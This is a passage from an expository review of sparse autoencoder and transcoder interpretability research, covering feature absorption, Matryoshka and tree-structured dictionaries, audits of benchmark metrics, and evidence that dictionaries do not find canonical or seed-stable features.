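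The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer fires if both pairs contain a difference. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation.

The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all sixteen possible inputs, but with enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer units ever fired. Eight first-layer units did all the computation by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each fired on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four fired on pairs with no difference. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network matches whole inputs to answers in a single step.

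The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut for much the same reason that it favors merging punctuation with commas. In this kind of transcoder, the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining a unit's outputs to all layers. A unit that writes a vector of length 1 into each of two layers adds $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, to the penalty, whereas two separate units that each write one such vector add 2. Once an early unit is active, letting it also write to later layers adds little to the penalty.

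The shortcut also splits up a category. The network has a single neuron for "both pairs differ", which is true of four of its sixteen possible inputs. The cross-layer transcoder instead had four units, one for each of those inputs. An ordinary transcoder, whose units can write only to their own layer, kept the second step and fired there exactly when both pairs differed. So one dictionary missed a category that the network is known to use, and another recovered it. But a lookup table is unusually easy to build for sixteen inputs, and a language model has too many possible inputs to list this way.

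The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also looked at how Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known software licence, which grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". An ordinary transcoder had units that respond to lists of present-tense verbs, which fired on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing their activation, at 0.7 times its usual strength, changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose units suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

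That is close to what a missing broad category would look like. The units work on lists unrelated to the memorised licence, so they are unlikely to be part of a single memorised response. Still, nobody knows the model's true computation here. The cross-layer transcoder may represent the model's handling of the licence correctly, with the ordinary one adding a step that the model doesn't rely on.

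### Groups that researchers assemble by hand

When a dictionary contains only fragments of a category, researchers can group the fragments themselves. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic call such a group a supernode. They collect units that contribute to an output and seem to play the same role, and treat them as one node in their diagram of the computation. They then increase or suppress the whole group at once and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the diagram.

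Success in such a test is good evidence that the units in the group matter and that the label describes their joint effect, but not that the model has one unit or direction for the category. Suppose a supernode groups the comma, period and question mark latents. On a comma, suppressing the group switches off only the comma latent. This would silence a downstream unit whether it responds to punctuation in general or just to a list of particular marks. Telling these two possibilities apart requires a mark that none of the three latents covers.

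Intervening on groups also works when the units are the model's own neurons instead of latents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons to repeat an Anthropic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires linking Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic had found in a different model with a transcoder. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

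The same two steps appear with two kinds of unit and in two models, which makes it more likely that they are part of the models' computation rather than artifacts of the tool. In both cases, people still chose the groups, and Arora and colleagues list finding a principled way to form them as an open problem.

One of their neurons in the "say a capital" group is more general than a fragment. Its automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state's name for most of 50 questions about different states. That result would be hard to get if the model had a separate mechanism for each state. All the questions were about state capitals, so it is unclear whether the neuron represents capitals in general.

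Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Their main evidence comes from sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated contribution, kept the best ones, set all others to their average value, and measured how much of the preference for the right verb form survived. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, as did a similar number of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the layer, before it combines them into that output, which cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. A better method for estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

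These are also different neurons from those in MIB, which were mostly entries of the residual stream. Both studies still weaken the assumption that SAE latents are better units by default. Neurons have no reconstruction error, and no separate training step can split or absorb them. But a small circuit only shows that a few units are enough for the task. Neurons can also be too narrow, as Cammarata's car neurons were in the larger image networks, and 200 neurons for singular and plural are far from a single unit for grammatical number.

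### Readable properties with little effect

Conversely, a dictionary can contain a latent for something the model represents but barely uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. The model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to respond deceptively. The researchers ranked an SAE's latents by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

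They then switched off groups of latents. Switching off 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, and switching off 54 flipped it on 27 percent. Switching off latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and switching off random ones flipped 1 percent. However, the probe-only latents shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared latents did.

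The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. The shared latents were partly chosen for their influence on the answer, which favored them in the comparison. When the researchers selected latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 versus 8.5 percent. Matching latents by decoder direction also ignores whether they fire, and switching off a latent that isn't firing does nothing. A selection that took activation into account flipped 17.6 percent of the answers with 16 latents, nearly three times as many as the 16 latents closest to the probe. So some of the mismatch comes from the way Tiwari and colleagues matched latents to the probe. This matters for missing categories because a latent that points in the same direction as a probe for punctuation may still have little to do with how the model handles punctuation.

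*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* has a cleaner example, although the model processes signals from a particle detector instead of text. The paper identifies latents for properties such as the brightness of an event and the quality of the signal. Removing or overwriting these latents, one at a time or in families, left the model's estimate of the neutrino's direction almost unchanged. Reconstruction error can't explain this, because replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction moved the estimate by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the researchers replaced every activation with the average activation.

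The researchers then trained a second output module on the same frozen activations to predict the error in the direction estimate. This module did depend on the latents for brightness and quality. The representation and the dictionary were the same in both cases, so the same latents can matter to one later computation and hardly at all to another.

### The test that is still missing

For a given category, the most direct test would combine three results in one study. First, an intervention would show that the model uses the category, even for new members. Second, the SAE would have no latent for the whole category, and the latents that each cover part of it would not together account for the intervention's effect. Third, another dictionary, trained without labels, would recover the category as a single latent, and changing that latent would have the predicted effect. No published study appears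 to have done all of this for a broad category in a language model.

The closest attempts each fall short in a different way. Chanin and colleagues showed that the model relies on the "starts with S" direction when it spells "short", a word on which the S latent doesn't activate. But their dictionary does have an S latent, and they tested only spelling prompts. For the order of two names, there is good evidence that the model uses the variable and that it is split across features, but the dictionary that captured it in one piece was built from labels. The units for lists of present-tense verbs came from a transcoder trained without labels, and they worked on new text. The claim that the other transcoder has no counterpart is weaker, because the researchers searched its units for one but didn't test whether some group of them would have the same effect.

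Name order would be a convenient case for completing the test, because the labelled averages already supply a direction that changes the model's answer. A researcher could train other kinds of SAE on the same attention head, look for a single latent that matches this direction, and swap that latent in sentences with names that were not in the SAE's training data.

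## Dictionaries designed to keep broad categories

Completing that test would require a dictionary that learns a broad category as a single latent without labels. The ordinary training loss makes this less likely, so researchers have changed the loss or built a hierarchy into the dictionary.

### Small dictionaries inside a large one

A small dictionary keeps a general punctuation latent because it has no room for the fragments. Bussmann and colleagues exploit this in the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which trains several small dictionaries inside a large one:

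1. The encoder computes an activation for every latent and keeps only the strongest, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The latents have a fixed order, with cut-off points along it. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the cut-offs come after 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector five times, each time using only the latents before one of the cut-offs.
4. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

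$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of cut-offs and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term reactivates latents that have stopped firing. The first group of latents contributes to all five reconstructions and produces one of them without the other 63,488 latents.

The three marks from the toy example illustrate how this affects punctuation. The dictionary has four latents, with cut-offs after the first and the fourth. Each mark's activation vector has a squared length of 2. The table gives the average error per mark.

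| Dictionary | Error, first latent only | Error, all four latents | Sum | Active latents per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General latent that always fires, plus a refinement for each mark | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Comma latent first, then latents for periods and question marks | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| General latent that stays off whenever a specific latent fires | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary loss includes only the error with all four latents. That error is zero in every row, so the dictionaries differ only in their sparsity penalty, which counts against the general latent. The nested loss also includes the error in the first column. In that column, a comma latent in first place leaves periods and question marks unexplained, and a general latent with holes leaves all three marks unexplained. The hierarchy therefore has the lowest nested loss unless the sparsity penalty for a second active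 latent is larger than the reduction in first-column error.

The argument depends on the first group being too small to hold the fragments, which may not be true in practice. A group of 2,048 latents has room for separate comma, period and question mark latents, and these marks are common enough to justify them. In that case, nested training doesn't guarantee that the general category survives. A parent and a child in the same group are always included in the same reconstructions, so the usual sparsity pressure against using both still applies.

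Specific latents in later groups can also absorb a general latent's cases if few latents may fire. Suppose only one latent can be active on a comma and there are five cut-offs, each with its own reconstruction. Using the general latent leaves an error of 0.67 in each reconstruction, or 3.33 in total. Using a comma latent from the second group instead leaves an error of 2 in the first reconstruction and none in the rest, so absorption still gives a lower total error. If the comma latent is in the last group, using it gives a total error of 8, so the general latent is better. A general latent is therefore least at risk of absorption by specific latents that come much later in the order.

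The general latent in the table is not a pure punctuation latent either, because its direction is the average of the directions for the three marks. The comma refinement therefore has to subtract a little of the other two. The first group hedges in this way because it is a narrow dictionary.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann's team trained their Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 5 percent on first letters, against 49 percent for the standard SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance, 70 percent instead of 72, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

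Results were similar in the small model trained on children's stories. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent that fired on female names without exception, as well as separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with only 1,000 latents, the general female-name latent no longer fired on either name.

The large drop in absorption is the best evidence for the design, but it was measured only on first letters, and a letter latent can have a low absorption rate while still matching its letter poorly. Nesting achieves low absorption with few active latents. In the 2026 measurements on the same layer, an ordinary Top-K SAE of the same width also reduced absorption to 3 percent, but it did so by allowing 160 active latents, and its letter latents were imprecise.

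Changes to the design suggest a trade-off between reducing absorption and reconstructing accurately. The team tried giving each reconstruction a weight proportional to the number of latents it adds, which makes the full dictionary count for more. The language model's loss when running on the reconstruction then matched its loss with a standard SAE, but absorption increased. Using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. With ten groups, the first containing only 384 latents, absorption fell slightly, but the reconstructions and the automated interpretability scores were much worse.

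The team also tested SAEs on a model that plays chess, where researchers can list in advance many of the properties a good dictionary should contain, such as which piece is on a given square. The Matryoshka SAE showed no clear advantage there and did slightly worse when many latents were active. They suggest that the chess model, whose activation vectors have only 512 entries, is too small to be representative. That may be right, but it was the only trained model for which they had a list of properties that didn't come from a probe.

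### Two unreliable metrics

Some of the published support for Matryoshka SAEs comes from two tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts separate. Both involve removing latents and looking at the effect on a classifier:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every nurse is a woman. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier now identifies professions correctly.
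- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per class, such as one per profession. Researchers switch off the latents that matter most to one probe and check whether the other probes still work.

Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six alternatives on both metrics. But Chanin audited six metrics from the same benchmark suite in May 2026, including these two, and recommends against using these two.

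One part of the audit scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents removed, the TPP score averaged 0.094, and two individual scores had to differ by at least 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from seed noise. Another part followed four SAEs, two of them Matryoshka SAEs, through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, both metrics declined during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

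The audit also used artificial activations with a known list of features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and compared each metric's scores with how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true ones. At the default setting of ten removed latents, the rank correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation fell to −0.64. Even at the default, SCR scored a perfect dictionary lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

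So the SCR and TPP results add little to the case for nesting. They would not have settled whether features match the language model's categories anyway, because both measure effects on classifiers that researchers trained, not on what the model does.

Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric, so the audit doesn't affect that result. *Tree SAE* independently supports it to some extent, reporting that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 small across several levels of sparsity. The audit's most reliable metric was a newer version of probing on a few latents, which uses 113 datasets. Bussmann and colleagues used an earlier suite of 35 probing tasks, on which their SAEs consistently beat the standard ones.

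Smaller design choices are harder to judge. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. If each variant is run only once, the number of groups that scores best may do so by chance.

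### Building the hierarchy in

Nested training encourages general latents, but it doesn't identify which specific latents belong under them. Researchers usually match general latents (parents) to specific ones (children) after training, by checking which latents fire together. *Tree SAE* shows that this can produce false matches. One latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but its supposed children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was always weakly active on those words. Another latent had no discernible meaning but fired on 20 percent of all tokens, so nearly any latent could be mistaken for its child.

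The paper's own design assigns parents to latents during training. It keeps the summed loss of the Matryoshka SAE and adds a gate that lets a child latent fire only if its parent fires. If the comma latent is a child of the punctuation latent, the punctuation latent can no longer switch off on commas. When a child latent stops firing, training moves it to a parent whose inputs still have a high reconstruction error.

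This rules out full absorption between an assigned parent and its child, but the SAE can still fail to represent the category properly. The parent can fire weakly, as the time latent did, or the comma latent can have no parent except the artificial root of the tree, so the gate does nothing. In tests on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents, tree-structured and Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same on absorption and splitting, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the summed loss they share. The tree-structured SAE did better with a smaller dictionary of 6,000 latents. Its main drawback is that many of its latents never fire.

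Tree SAEs did find more parent-child pairs in which the decoder directions of both features were close to the direction of a probe for the child. This criterion comes from the same paper as Tree SAEs, and their loss was designed to satisfy it, so it is a less independent test than the absorption scores.

A stricter design gives every general latent its own small dictionary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) bases this design on earlier findings about how language models represent categories. According to those findings, one direction represents whether something is a dog, and each breed is a point in a separate low-dimensional space. The SAE copies this arrangement by using a top-level latent to detect the general concept and that latent's small dictionary to represent the more specific ones.

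Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared this design with five others on image data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Their version had 361 general latents with 16 children each. Parents and children fired together as intended, but the hierarchy had little meaning. The researchers measured a latent's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it, and children were often less specific than their parents.

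The Matryoshka design with nested dictionary sizes did better at keeping parent latents active, but most of its linked latents were abstract, with no clear difference in generality between parent and child. A related design that nests the number of *active* latents, rather than the number available, had about 1,370 groups of parents and children, compared with about 100 for nested sizes and 225 for a plain Top-K SAE. It was also the only design with more than a negligible number of groups deeper than two levels. For example, it had a latent for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens.

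For every design except the one with separate small dictionaries, the scores in these comparisons leave out the worst cases of absorption. Grandien and colleagues inferred the hierarchy for those designs by looking at which latents fired together, so a parent that was usually silent when its child fired would never have entered the hierarchy.

Even so, they found a weaker form of absorption in all the main designs. When parent and child were both active, the parent tended to be weaker if the child was stronger. This resembles the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments. The absorption metric used for Gemma 2 2B doesn't count partial absorption, so Matryoshka SAEs could have a good deal of it despite their 5 percent rate.

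### Frequent is not the same as used

Nested training favours latents that remove the most reconstruction error when few latents are available. Capturing a feature removes more error if the feature occurs often and contributes a lot to the activation vector. Bussmann and colleagues confirm that latents in early groups fire more often than those in later groups.

Neither property tells us whether the model uses a category. A broad category that is rare, such as legal Latin, may never enter an early group. If it is in the same late group as its members, the grouping does not protect it from them. Features with shorter vectors can also be missed, as the repeated names were in GPT-2 small, although the model relied on them.

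The opposite mistake is also possible, because a Matryoshka SAE can keep a broad category that the model never uses. Like an ordinary SAE, it would learn the same dictionary for two models with identical activation vectors, even if the first responds only to the general punctuation direction $p$ and the second only to the directions for specific marks. If that dictionary has a general punctuation latent, it misses nothing important about the first model but includes a category that the second never uses.

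### Training on the model's behaviour

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced a way to train an SAE on how its reconstruction affects the model's output. The method replaces the activation vector with the SAE's output, runs the rest of the model, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities plus a sparsity penalty. It leaves out reconstruction error because an SAE trained to minimise that error may use much of its capacity on features that hardly affect the model.

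In the toy example, this works well for the first model. Only $p$ affects the output, so a single latent with direction $p$ is enough for all three marks. It fires with strength 1, whereas a comma latent that points halfway between $p$ and $c_1$ would need a strength of 1.41 to supply the same amount of $p$, so the general latent has the lower penalty. For the second model, the same training would produce three specific latents.

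However, a real model probably uses both the category and its members. It may treat all punctuation alike for one purpose and distinguish commas from periods for another. The SAE then has to supply $p$ and $c_1$ together, and the sparsest way to do that is again a single merged latent. End-to-end training can drop features that the model ignores, but it doesn't stop a category from fragmenting when the model also uses its members.

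The model may reach the same output in a different way, so a second version of the method adds the reconstruction errors at all later layers to the loss. The model's intermediate steps then have to stay close to the originals too.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a cheaper variant on a few of their SAEs. They trained them in the ordinary way first, then briefly continued with a loss that mixes reconstruction error (MSE) and KL divergence:

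$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

The factor $\alpha$, which training treats as a constant, puts the two terms on the same scale, so $\beta$ sets the weight of the model's behaviour relative to reconstruction. With $\beta = 1$, the two have equal weight. This stage starts from a finished dictionary, so it seems more likely to adjust existing latents than to reassemble a category that has already split.

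### Selecting latents by their effect on predictions

Martin-Linares and Ling's distilled Matryoshka SAE, posted at the end of 2025, trains on reconstruction but uses the model's next-token prediction to decide which latents to carry over into the next round of training.

On each token, they compute how the model's next-token loss would respond to a small change in the activation vector. This is the gradient $g$. For a latent that fires with strength $a$ and has decoder direction $d$ of length 1, the score is

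$$|\,a \,(g \cdot d)\,|,$$

which is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. A latent's overall score is the 99th percentile of these values across tokens. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score, and call it the core.

The next round keeps only the core latents' encoder directions, which stay frozen, and resets everything else, including the whole decoder. In a seven-round run on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were in the core after both of the last two rounds. Their encoder directions were then used to train new SAEs at several levels of sparsity.

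As a check, they trained another SAE with a core of 197 random directions. Its core latents almost stopped activating during training, while the distilled ones stayed active. The new SAEs also matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several metrics, particularly absorption and RAVEL, the test of facts about cities. The RAVEL result matters most here because that test measures how interventions affect the model's own answers, and Chanin's audit found that one of its two scores was among the more dependable. Automated interpretability scores dropped sharply in the sparsest SAEs.

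It is less clear whether the model uses the 197 latents as categories. The random core is a weak comparison, since almost any direction from a trained SAE should be more useful than a random one. A core of 197 frequently active latents from an ordinary Matryoshka SAE would have been a harder test. The core's stability also comes partly from the method, because a latent that lasts from one round to the next keeps its frozen encoder direction. It has to score highly again, but it isn't learned again independently.

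The score itself can't tell a category from its fragments. Suppose that the model uses only $p$, so that $g$ has no component along $c_1$. On a comma, a general latent fires with strength 1 and scores $|g \cdot p|$. A merged comma latent fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$ along $(p + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and scores

$$|g \cdot (p + c_1)| = |g \cdot p|,$$

exactly the same. The comma latent gets full credit for the punctuation direction that its decoder carries. Selection by this score can discard latents with little influence, but it gives no reason to prefer the general latent when both are available. It also can't recover a general latent that training never found, because the candidates come only from the core and the first group.

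The 99th percentile may favour broad latents simply because they fire more often. If it covers all sampled tokens, as the formula implies, a latent that fires on fewer than 1 percent of them scores zero, however much it matters when it fires. A comma latent would easily exceed 1 percent, but a semicolon latent probably wouldn't.

### What public dictionaries use

Most researchers don't train their own SAEs, so the designs used in the large public collections matter more in practice than the best result in a paper. Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection in which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption, covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. The project's web page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, makes the stronger claim that this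 training helps SAEs "resolve flaws". The technical paper, however, lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem, and it evaluates reconstruction, firing rates and interpretability but not absorption.

Gemma Scope 2's training also included a penalty on latents that fire too often, which may work against very broad categories. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty can eliminate every latent that fires on more than 10 percent of tokens. Punctuation makes up about a tenth of ordinary English text, so a single latent for all punctuation would be close to that limit. The penalty could therefore split the category across several latents, even though the nested loss favors keeping it in one.

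The other large recent collection, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), doesn't use nesting. It has SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents each. The team describes a plain Top-K rule that keeps 50 or 100 latents per token, with an auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents. Plain Top-K SAEs on Gemma 2 2B showed much less absorption when more latents could fire. Absorption rates on Qwen models could be quite different, but someone looking for a broad category would do better to start with the SAEs that keep 100 latents.

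This collection does contain broad latents. In one demonstration, a Qwen model had started mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, and the team stopped it by suppressing a single latent for Chinese text. If that latent fails to activate on some Chinese words because a narrower latent activates instead, the same fix would fail on those words.

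## Evidence that there is no single set of features

Anyone who uses a public collection of SAEs such as Qwen-Scope has to choose a width, meaning the number of latents in the dictionary. If a language model has one true list of features, some dictionary should match it best, and splitting and absorption are errors. If there is no such list, separate latents for commas and periods may describe the model as well as a single latent for punctuation. Several research groups have concluded that SAEs, at least, do not find one true list.

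### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions of it), complete (it includes every feature needed to explain the model) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers once hoped that neurons or attention heads would meet this standard, and Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" later raised the same hope for very wide SAEs.

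In the toy example, the four directions $p$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ would be the canonical set. A dictionary with one latent for all three marks is incomplete, because its latent doesn't distinguish a comma from a period. A dictionary with one latent per mark is not atomic, because each latent's decoder direction combines $p$ with the direction specific to that mark.

Leask and colleagues argue that the same dilemma applies to real dictionaries. In their view, small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no width gives a canonical set. They tested each part of this claim with a new method.

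### Stitching dictionaries together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from one SAE to another's sum. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one sometimes lowered the reconstruction error and sometimes raised it. Latents that lowered the error carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and were called novel latents. Latents that raised it duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and were called reconstruction latents.

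The toy example shows why the error can rise. A single latent for all three marks reconstructs a comma with an error of 0.67. Adding a comma latent from a larger dictionary raises the error to 1.33, because both latents now add the punctuation direction to the reconstruction. The comma latent helps only if the general latent is removed, and then periods and question marks need replacement latents too. Leask and colleagues therefore swapped latents in groups, which they formed by linking latents from the two SAEs whose decoder directions were similar enough.

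Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by a rule of thumb. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error, and latents above it tended to increase it.

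By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". On text that activates this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. The other latents without a close counterpart showed a similar pattern on average, which is good evidence that the smaller SAE was missing something rather than just representing it coarsely.

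The researchers then went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. On average, adding latents raised L0, swapping lowered it, and both reduced the error. A wider dictionary therefore captures some new information and also represents old information with fewer active latents. Some of the latents that represented old information resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as expected if sparsity favours composed latents such as "red triangle".

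If a small dictionary misses some features, that is only weak evidence against a canonical set, because a wider dictionary could contain them all. The argument depends more on whether the extra latents in wide dictionaries are atomic.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE's latents. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of a few of its own units, called meta-latents.

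The meta-SAE decomposed a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents into 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany, famous people and words that start with a capital E, among others. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

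To check that such breakdowns made sense beyond a few examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. Its answer was correct for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse. The wide dictionary's latents are therefore, to a fair extent, combinations of a narrow dictionary's latents.

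A meta-SAE could help find missing categories. In the toy example, the comma, period and question mark latents all contain $p$, so a meta-SAE might recover punctuation as a meta-latent that all three share. But a meta-SAE is also an SAE, with its own limit on active units, so it could fragment categories too, and its units aren't guaranteed to be atomic.

The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But it leaves 45 percent unexplained. In the toy example, the comma latent is half $p$ and half $c_1$, so a meta-latent for punctuation would explain 50 percent of it and leave out what makes it specific to commas. Similarly, "famous German scientist" does not single out Einstein. The unexplained part could include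 a direction specific to Einstein, which the model might use to recall facts about him and which might itself be atomic.

The breakdown also describes only the latents' directions, not how the model uses them. Leask and colleagues did not test whether later layers respond separately to the "scientist" and "Germany" parts of the Einstein latent.

Leask and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied only two models, GPT-2 small (2019) and Gemma 2 2B (2024), both tiny by current standards, and no very large SAEs. The GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with a sparsity penalty, which favours merged latents whether or not the model has atomic features. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and their results support the narrower conclusion that widening an SAE is unlikely to produce such units.

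### The same training with another seed

Researchers can test the remaining property, uniqueness, by training the same SAE twice with different seeds, the numbers that set the random initial weights. If the data and the objective determined the dictionary, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared individual latents and found much less agreement than an earlier result had suggested. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* had reported that its training runs on GPT-2 small were robust to a change between two seeds.

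"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and only 30 percent for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

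Across nine training runs on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one run. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and whose description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

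Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. Agreement also fell when more latents could fire, even though absorption becomes less common then. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and varied only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52 percent of latents recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent.

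The proportions depended on the type of SAE. The table shows some of the variants compared. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that recur in nearly all runs | Latents that recur in almost none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| Top-K | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-K | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

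The SAEs in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, but the Top-K SAE has three times as many latents that almost never recur. The underlying model is the same for both, so this difference must come from the SAEs.

The unstable latents, which rarely recurred, also mattered less. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. Even when the researchers compensated by switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, the unstable ones had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to be narrower. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings.

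With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. On a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stable latents disappeared. The stable latents in the trained model therefore seem to reflect something the model learned, rather than just the SAE's training method.

### Making dictionaries agree

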